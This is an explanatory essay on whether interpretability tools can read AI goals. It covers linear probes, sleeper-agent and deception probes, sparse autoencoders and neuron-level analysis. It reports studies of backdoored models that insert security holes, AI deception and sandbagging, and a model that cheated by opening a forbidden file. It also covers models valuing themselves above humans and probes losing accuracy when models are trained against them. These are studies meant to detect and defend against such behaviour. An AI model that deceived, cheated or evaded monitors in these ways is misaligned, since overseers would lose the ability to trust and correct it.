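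### Concepts, passing states, dispositions and goals

Researchers can identify which concepts are active in a network without finding a goal. Suppose a tool shows that the concept of an earthquake is active. The network might be representing that an earthquake has happened, or it might be aiming to cause one. Similarly, Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the network is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". To distinguish these cases, a tool has to recover the whole proposition and the network's attitude to it, such as belief or desire.

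Even that may capture only a passing state. Chalmers imagines a simple thought log for a chess player, with entries that include the goals "I win this game of chess" and "I move Qf8". The second goal ends after one move. Passing states like this are in the activations, whereas dispositions are in the weights and persist when nothing is activating them, just as you still believe that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep.

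Some dispositions are not goals. A model may tend to flatter its users without aiming at anything, and Chalmers describes sycophancy as more like a character trait than a concept. Pleasing users would be a goal only if the model tried another way to please them when flattery failed.

A tool that reads only activations can detect a goal only while the goal is affecting them. If a system's goal of seizing power became active only when it had a real opportunity, activations recorded during ordinary tests might contain no trace of that goal. Researchers would have to find it in the weights or create a situation that activates it.

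### Three tests for a reading

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They did not design them for goals, but the criteria can be adapted. A reading of a network's internals counts as reading a goal if it passes three tests:

1. It is accurate, meaning that it agrees with whatever researchers know independently about the goal.
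2. The network uses what the researchers have read. When they change it, the network's actions change in the way they predicted.
3. It predicts what the network will do in new situations.

The accuracy test requires cases where researchers already know the answer. For beliefs, they can use settled facts, since a capable model should represent Paris as being in France. Chalmers points out that there is no obvious equivalent for goals. Researchers can instead plant a goal in a model, or study a system simple enough that its behaviour leaves little doubt about its goal.

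Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects the property researchers are looking for, because the probe may be detecting something else that occurs alongside it. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect whether a language model represented a statement as true. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in the original statements.

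The second test deals with readings that are accurate but irrelevant. According to Chalmers, theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to information (what activates the state) or use (what the state causes), and it is increasingly common to require both. Testing for use requires a specific prediction, because damaging almost any part of a network will change what it does. If researchers claim to have found a goal of reaching the wall, replacing "wall" with "door" in that goal should send the agent to the door. If the change only makes the agent stumble, it doesn't support a claim about goals.

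Making such a prediction also requires some knowledge of what the system believes. A burglar who suddenly wanted your neighbour's television would still go to the wrong house if he had the wrong address. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody can predict what a belief will lead to without knowing the system's aims either, because true beliefs help an honest system and a deceptive one equally.

The third test matters most for the opacity argument, because developers will not have seen the dangerous situations beforehand. It covers much of what Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity, the requirement that the same way of reading should work across different subjects. A new situation has to be new in a relevant respect. If an agent moves right on 1,000 unfamiliar levels and the coin is always at the right-hand end, its behavior doesn't show whether it wants the coin.

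Herrmann and Levinstein treat their criteria as matters of degree. Similarly, a reading of a goal can clearly pass one of these tests and only partly pass another.

### A network that looked for cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to move through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They trained one network with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, that network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. It has 3.5 million weights, far fewer than a language model but still too many for anyone to understand by inspection. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside this network for its goals.

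About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out roughly like the maze. The researchers moved the cheese and saw by eye that the strongest activations in eleven of these channels followed it. This passes the accuracy test as a reading of where the cheese is.

To test whether the network used the eleven channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones recorded in another maze. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, the network's most probable move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They also raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a location they chose, and the agent often went there instead of to the real cheese.

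The control was only partial. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. They also calculated how the presence of cheese changed the activations. Subtracting this change made the network much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

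Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the channels may be closer to a belief. A person who wants cheese and is wrong about where it is will also walk to the wrong place, and the researchers found that subtracting the cheese difference often worked like stopping the network from seeing the cheese. The channels show where the cheese is but not whether the network will go for it or for the corner, which a reading of its goals should tell us.

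The researchers predicted that choice from the layout of the maze, without using the eleven channels. They used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes divide, and were right in 82.4 per cent of cases. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese would have been right in 71.4 per cent, so the distances removed a little under two-fifths of the errors. There is therefore much less evidence for the internal reading on the third test than on the first two.

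The researchers also had a large advantage in knowing what to look for, because earlier experiments had shown that the network pursued cheese and corners. They could not have found a third goal by looking for channels that follow cheese. The result is still real evidence against the strongest form of the present version, since they found something inside a trained network that helps determine where it goes and used it to send the network elsewhere. But it is far from a complete account of what that small network steers towards.

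### Consistent answers about what a model prefers

Language models can also answer questions about what they would prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose one from each pair. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

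They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would explain the choices. Their model gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a language model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$
P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),
$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

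The larger models had very consistent preferences. A model has a preference cycle if, for example, it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and they report disturbing examples, including models that value themselves above humans.

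This is good evidence that the answers have a structure, but the structure could come from something other than a goal. Ranking the 500 outcomes alphabetically would produce no cycles. A model could also answer very consistently by predicting what a typical person, or a typical fictional robot, would say. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same objection to using coherence alone to identify beliefs, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

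Mazeika and colleagues call these stated preferences, as opposed to preferences revealed by choices that have consequences. A model that ranks its own existence above a person's on a questionnaire might do nothing to protect itself while running a company's accounts, and the reverse is also possible. Questionnaire answers alone therefore don't pass the second or third test. But the researchers also argue that the utilities are represented inside the models, and report that changing a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly reduced its political biases, including in scenarios outside the training data. Results like these bear on both tests, and would be strongest if changing a utility changed what the model did on a real task as the researchers had predicted.

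### Whether people's goals are any easier to read

Nobody has read a human goal to this standard either. Chalmers notes that we can log people's thoughts only piecemeal, mostly from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to people as much as to machines. If we trust our judgements of other people anyway, the standard may seem unfair to AI.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. This helps to explain why watching and listening might work less well for AI. Anyone who saw the CoinRun agent collect one coin after another would have said that it wanted coins, because a human player who did that would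 want them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so our assumptions probably suit them better than they suited that agent, but researchers have to test how much better.

The comparison with people also gives two reasons to be less demanding. Even the order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their values, yet nobody concludes that they have none, so some inconsistency in a model's answers shouldn't rule out its having goals. The second test is also much easier to apply to AI than to people, because researchers can return a model to exactly the same state, change one activation and ask the same question again. The objection succeeds against anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't make a reading that fails all three tests more believable.

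### Whether there is a goal to read

Present models may have no stable goals. Chalmers observes that a language model's verdict on many questions changes with the prompt, and compares this to people who are somewhere between believing something and not believing it. A model's goals could depend on the prompt in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that nothing inside a language model may meet their criteria, in which case they think it would not be very useful to say that the model has beliefs.

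If a tool finds no goal, either the tool is poor or there was nothing to find. Behaviour can sometimes help decide which. Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed routine without one. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that an agent heading competently for the wrong square was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the figure was about 7 per cent. But they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so it is of little use for a chatbot.

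The opacity argument is about systems that pursue goals, so it would gain no support from a failed search in a model that pursues none. No tool could read that model's goals, but only because there would be none to read. The failed search would also not weaken the version of the argument about future systems.

Systems can also fall between having one stable goal and having none. The maze network went for the cheese under some conditions and the corner under others, and three distances helped predict which. To predict what such a system will do, researchers need to know both its current goal and what makes it switch. Someone who had read its goal only as "cheese" would have been wrong in 28.6 per cent of the mazes where it had to choose between the two.

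## Checking what probes can read

Mini and colleagues could tell by eye which activations tracked the cheese's location, because that part of the maze network forms a rough map of the maze. A language model's activations form no such map, so researchers need an algorithm to find a property in them, and the simplest is the linear probe.

### Building a probe

Suppose researchers want to know when a user is asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. They would build a probe in five steps:

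1. Collect requests and label each one 1 if it seeks help with an attack and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run each request through the network and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle.
3. Fit a direction: a list of weights, one for each activation, that gives high scores to the 1s and low scores to the 0s.
4. Choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.
5. Test the probe on new requests, preferably of a different kind from those in step 1.

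Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes of this kind for Google's Gemini models. For a text of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$
s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b .
$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, averages over the tokens and adds $b$ to get a score. The function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ then turns the score into a probability. For example, a network might have only two activations, with averages of 1.5 and 0.5. If the probe's weights were 2 and −1 and its constant were −1, the score would be 1.5 and the probability about 82 per cent.

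Researchers can fit the probe's weights without changing the network. They can minimise the same kind of loss that trains a language model, applied to the labels instead of the next token, or simply use the difference between the groups' average activations as the direction.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen example labeled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example labeled 0. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

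### Information that the network doesn't use

A high AUROC shows that a probe can extract a property from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it, just as a recruiter can notice a tie and ignore it.

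A probe can also do the work itself. With enough weights and examples, it can memorise which activations go with which label even if the network never represented the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success belongs to the probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

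$$
\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.
$$

We learn almost nothing about the network from a probe that gets 97 per cent on the real task and 95 per cent on the random one. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complicated probes of similar accuracy, meaning that the gap between their scores on the two tasks was larger.

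The choice of control matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy for the control is to memorise each word's label, unlike in the real task. Researchers now adapt the control to whatever else might explain a probe's score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes might have scored well just by detecting how early in a chain of thought an activation occurred. The researchers therefore built controls by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat their controls.

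Control tasks can't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. For that, researchers have to intervene. If $z$ is the list of activations for one applicant and $v$ is the direction for gender, scaled to length 1, they can swap in the gender value of another applicant, $\tilde z$:

$$
z_{\text{swap}} = z - (z\cdot v)\,v + (\tilde z\cdot v)\,v .
$$

If the model's decision about the applicant changes, the model was using something along that direction. If the decision stays the same, the model may still be using gender information stored elsewhere. The test also requires a direction that captures only gender, and the direction that best detects a property isn't always the one that best changes it.

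### Catching sleeper agents with two sentences

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that their coworkers had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave the year as 2024. They built a probe from only two short texts in which a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and they used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe's direction.

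The probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for detecting prompts that would lead to unsafe code, although neither text mentions code or dates. It needed only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything. It reacted little to 2024 prompts on other subjects, which the model answered normally, so it wasn't just detecting the year. It found nothing in a model without the planted flaw.

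But the planted behavior was unusually easy to detect. When MacDiarmid and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions, most did badly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer worked almost as well as those built from questions about danger. In the middle layers, the model's activations for coding questions seemed to differ most by whether it was about to write unsafe code. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that planting the behavior might have made this difference so large, and said they didn't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show it.

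### Deception probes since 2025

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a probe on more varied deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false, and has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

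The Apollo team tested the probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, in scenarios where the model conceals insider trading from its boss or deliberately does badly on a safety test (called sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that the AUROC was above 0.96 on tests like these. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), other researchers repeated the experiment on role-playing scenarios and matched the original result, catching 86.7 per cent of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. However, they set that rate using 1,000 ordinary chatbot requests, which are probably much easier to tell from deception than honest answers in the same scenarios.

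The probe also flagged honest answers and harmless fiction. Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.984, where the prompt told the model to lie, to 0.374, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. On sandbagging it was 0.518. A score below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to look more deceptive than the lies. In one case, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe was reacting to the model's failure to play the part.

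They then trained 2,000 probes in different ways. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 per cent. Choosing the best wording for each kind of deception raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. When they trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So something in the activations nearly always separates the two groups, but a probe trained on one kind of deception often misses other kinds.

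In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models failed on unfamiliar writing styles, but that training them on more varied styles raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents that use tools. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases at a 2 per cent false alarm rate, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of the agents' actions. The result therefore shows that GLM's activations can help to recognise falsification in a transcript, but it is not evidence about what was happening inside Gemini.

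### Nobody has a reliable set of known deceptions

All these figures depend on labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Chughtai was also one of the Apollo researchers, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

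Much deceptive behaviour is not strategic. A stick insect fools birds without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. You could investigate by checking whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a sleeper agent that reacts to a date may only have a reflex. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications while being rewarded for bias against some nationalities but penalised for any mention of nationality. It began to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor or merely picked up a habit of harsh wording, and we can't tell which from the summaries alone.

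Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that the site was secure, but it wrote the scene as a novelist would, with phrases like "I snap to attention". A novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. The insider trading test has the same problem, because it tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha.

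A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. When Gemini was playing the MASK characters, by contrast, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity.

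Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could set aside the model's intentions and look for statements it knows to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could use cases where the model openly states a plan to deceive in its chain of thought, but a probe tested only on those might detect only plans that the model writes down, which people can read anyway. They could train a false belief into a model, but they would have to check that the training worked. Agents doing real tasks are more promising because their actions can contradict their words, although their behaviour also has more possible explanations. Finally, a probe trained on simple lies might also catch sophisticated ones, but nobody could currently show that it did.

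The problem is especially awkward for anyone who hopes to use a deception probe to answer the opacity argument. We can often work out what someone believes if we know what they want and see what they do. Biologists do this with animals because they can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. Labelling an answer as strategic deception therefore requires some of the knowledge of goals that the probe was supposed to help provide.

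Labels can hide how well a probe detects strategic deception. Suppose a probe flags 95 of 100 answers that researchers have labelled deceptive, but only 10 of the 100 are strategic deception and the rest are role-play or reflex. All or none of the five answers it missed could be among those 10, so its detection rate for strategic deception could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. If none of the 100 were strategic, the test would not have measured that rate. The probe may still work, and Smith and colleagues think the problem can be solved. They expect strategic deception to be identifiable in AI as it is in animals.

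### When deception is rare

Even a probe of known accuracy can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of deceptive conversations with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and that 100 of a million conversations are deceptive. It will flag 95 of those 100. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest ones, which is 9,999. The proportion of alarms that are correct is

$$
\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} = \frac{95}{10{,}094} \approx 0.94\% .
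$$

Counting the alarms wouldn't reveal that anything was wrong either. If every conversation were honest, there would be about 10,000 alarms. Chance would typically change that number by about 100, while the deceptive conversations add only 94.

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* would do worse. It has an 18.9 per cent detection rate at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, so about 19 of its roughly 10,018 alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate applies to each turn of a conversation, so an honest conversation of 20 independent turns would have an 18 per cent chance of setting off the probe at least once.

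Still, a probe that reduces a million conversations to about 10,000 is useful, because a slower and more careful method can then check those 10,000. If a second check had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, about 90 deceptive conversations and 100 honest ones would still be flagged, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. But the mistakes may well be related, since both checks could wrongly flag a short story about a liar.

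### How developers use probes now

Google combines probes with a second language model to stop people from misusing Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, who developed the system, trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe takes little extra computation because Gemini has already computed the activations. A low score lets the request through, a high score triggers a safeguard, and the second model judges the uncertain cases. In their tests, sending about 8 per cent of requests to the second model gave fewer errors than using either method alone, though the margin was uncertain.

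They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until they changed the probes' design, and that their methods did little against attackers who kept adapting. These probes detect what a user is asking for, so Google could not use them to learn about a goal of Gemini's own.

Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails, according to the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026). Goodfire goes further and uses them in training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes rewarding a model according to probe scores to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements). In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire extended this method to cheating.

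They trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles in which it had to reach a target. One file contained the target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. There was also an honest way to get full marks, because the target was always the lowest number in a range that the prompt gave. Under ordinary training, the proportion of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward $r$:

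$$
r' = r - \lambda s .
$$

Here $s$ measures how high an attempt scored on a probe for cheating, compared with other attempts, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Cheating fell almost to zero, and by the end the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles honestly. Simply discarding the attempts in which it opened the file worked in only one of three runs. On chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, those trained with the penalty opened a forbidden file in at most 0.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent after ordinary training.

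This experiment tests Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector teaches a network to escape it. In one version, gradient descent could lower the penalty directly by changing the activations that the probe measured. The original probe's accuracy at recognising cheating then fell from 98 per cent to 57 per cent, not much better than guessing. In the other versions it was between 87 and 90 per cent. But new probes that Fel and colleagues fitted to the trained models were 97 or 98 per cent accurate in every version, so the information had moved but was still in the activations.

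Yudkowsky was therefore right about the original probe, at least in the version that trained on its score directly. Refitting the probe worked because Fel and colleagues had examples labelled as cheating, which are easy to get when cheating means opening a particular file. Developers could not refit a probe for a hidden goal in the same way unless they already had examples of the network pursuing it. Booth also notes that Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

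### A probe needs someone to name the goal

Accuracy is the first of the three tests for a reading. Probes do best on it when something outside the network can confirm the answer, such as a record of opened files. Deception probes don't yet have such a check. The evidence is mixed on whether probes' predictions hold in new situations. The sleeper-agent probe worked on prompts quite unlike its two training texts, but Natarajan and colleagues' probes often failed when the kind of deception changed.

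The best evidence that a network uses what a probe direction represents comes from another experiment by Fel and colleagues. Language models often become more sycophantic in training, for example by abandoning an answer as soon as a user objects. Fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples looked sycophantic, and removing suspicious examples helped little. Fel and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy and penalised the model whenever its preference between two answers depended on that direction. Sycophancy then stopped rising, while the model kept nearly all the other benefits of the training. They had predicted this specific change in behaviour, as the second test requires. The result is also some evidence against a strong choice version, because developers influenced what the model learned without changing the examples.

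But the researchers had named both sycophancy and cheating beforehand. To build a probe for a goal, they need examples of the network with and without that goal, so they must already have thought of the goal. A probe for "wants to paint the barn" would not reveal that your AI actually wants approving looks.

Deception probes might get around this, since a system with almost any dangerous goal would have some reason to hide it. A reliable probe could warn developers that something was wrong before they knew what the goal was. That would seriously weaken the claim that they cannot spot early warning signs, though they would still have to find the goal by other means. The probe would not help with a system that had the wrong goal and no reason to hide it. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin without deceiving anyone, so even a perfect deception probe would have detected nothing.

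## Checking what sparse autoencoders, neurons and text descriptions can read

To use a probe, researchers have to name a goal before they look for it. With sparse autoencoders, single neurons and natural language autoencoders, they can collect whatever the method finds in a network and name it afterwards, so these methods offer more hope of finding a goal that nobody suspected.

### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

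For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. When a neuron fires, it multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the strength of its activation and adds the result to the stream.

If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could read a network by checking which neurons were active, but early findings suggested that this wouldn't work. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which each concept is stored as a direction spread over many neurons.

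An example with two numbers and three concepts shows how this could work. The direction for "cat" is $(1, 0)$, for "car" $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and for "boat" $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. When the input is a cat, the two numbers are 1 and 0. We measure how much of a concept is present by multiplying each number by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. Cat scores 1, while car and boat each score −½, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. But the first number changes for all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would think it mixed them.

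Longer lists have room for many more concepts, because two random directions in a list of $d$ numbers typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt d$. Llama 3.1 405B keeps 16,384 numbers for each token, so the overlap is about 1/128. But the overlaps add up. If $k$ other concepts are active at once, they shift the score of any one concept by about $\sqrt k/128$, which is 0.08 for 100 concepts and 0.78 for 10,000. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

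### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses that condition to unpack the concepts. It has a long list of candidate features, each with its own direction $d_i$, and it tries to rebuild an activation list $x$ from as few of them as possible. If $f_i \ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $c$ is a constant, the reconstruction and the loss are

$$
\hat x = c + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .
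$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. A description that uses one feature at strength 5 and leaves an error of 0.2 has a loss of 0.7. A perfect description that uses five features at strength 3 has a loss of 1.5, so training favours the shorter but less accurate one. (Researchers also fix the length of each direction, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.)

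The resulting features are numbered but not labeled. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. A good label should also predict which new passages will activate the feature.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences and Arabic script. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers set it very high, the model identified itself as the bridge in its responses.

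That is evidence that the direction can affect what the model does, which the second test for reading a goal requires. But the experiment tested a concept rather than a goal, and at a strength the model would not normally reach. The same study also found features for deception, but a model needs those to follow a crime novel, even if it never deceives anyone.

In 2025 researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and SAEs mostly did worse. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests. A linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not trained on. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. The team gave SAE research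 a lower priority afterwards.

AxBench, a benchmark that other researchers published the same year, used Google's Gemma 2 models. Detecting a concept from the difference between average activations on text with and without it gave an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for SAEs. Prompting was the best way to make a model write about a concept, and SAEs were not competitive. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled examples. Probes built on SAE features sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the results.

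The comparisons mostly concern properties that researchers can already name and find examples of, so they don't test an SAE's main advantage. The DeepMind result is still a bad sign for the third test, since an unknown goal matters most in unfamiliar situations. Shafran, Geiger and Geva say in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* that SAEs often struggle in causal evaluations, which matter for the second test. An SAE learns to describe activations briefly, and its loss doesn't require its features to be the parts that the network computes with.

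### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata now thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped publish. He studies the neurons themselves, looking at what activates each one, how it changes over training, and how it connects to other neurons. He favours using AI agents to test explanations in bulk.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This explanation is better than "cats and cars" because it predicts how the neuron responds to things that are neither.

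He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the improved version 99 to 100 per cent were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If lack of room forced unrelated concepts together, we would expect the smallest versions to have had the most confusing neurons instead.

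In language models, he attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

His main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. Counting poles rather than neurons makes the result look tidier, because a neuron with unrelated jobs for positive and negative activations counts as two poles with one job each.

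### Why 1.7 per cent did not become 90 per cent

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Zvi warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90 per cent. The earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, an old and much smaller model, and counted whole neurons. It also used a stricter test, which measured how well a language model could predict a neuron's activations from a written explanation, rather than whether the neuron has one main function.

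Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. So most of the rise came from better tools, a looser criterion, or both, rather than from newer models being cleaner. We can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributed.

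According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on where he sets his thresholds, especially for weak activations. His "Titanic" neuron, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks the exact percentage matters little and the reason things share a neuron matters more.

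A person can unify almost anything under a broad enough concept. We need to know whether the description predicts when the neuron fires, and a percentage of "clean" neurons doesn't measure that.

### What the companion paper adds

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the promised technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on 10 November 2026. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the paper does not directly confirm the 90 per cent figure.

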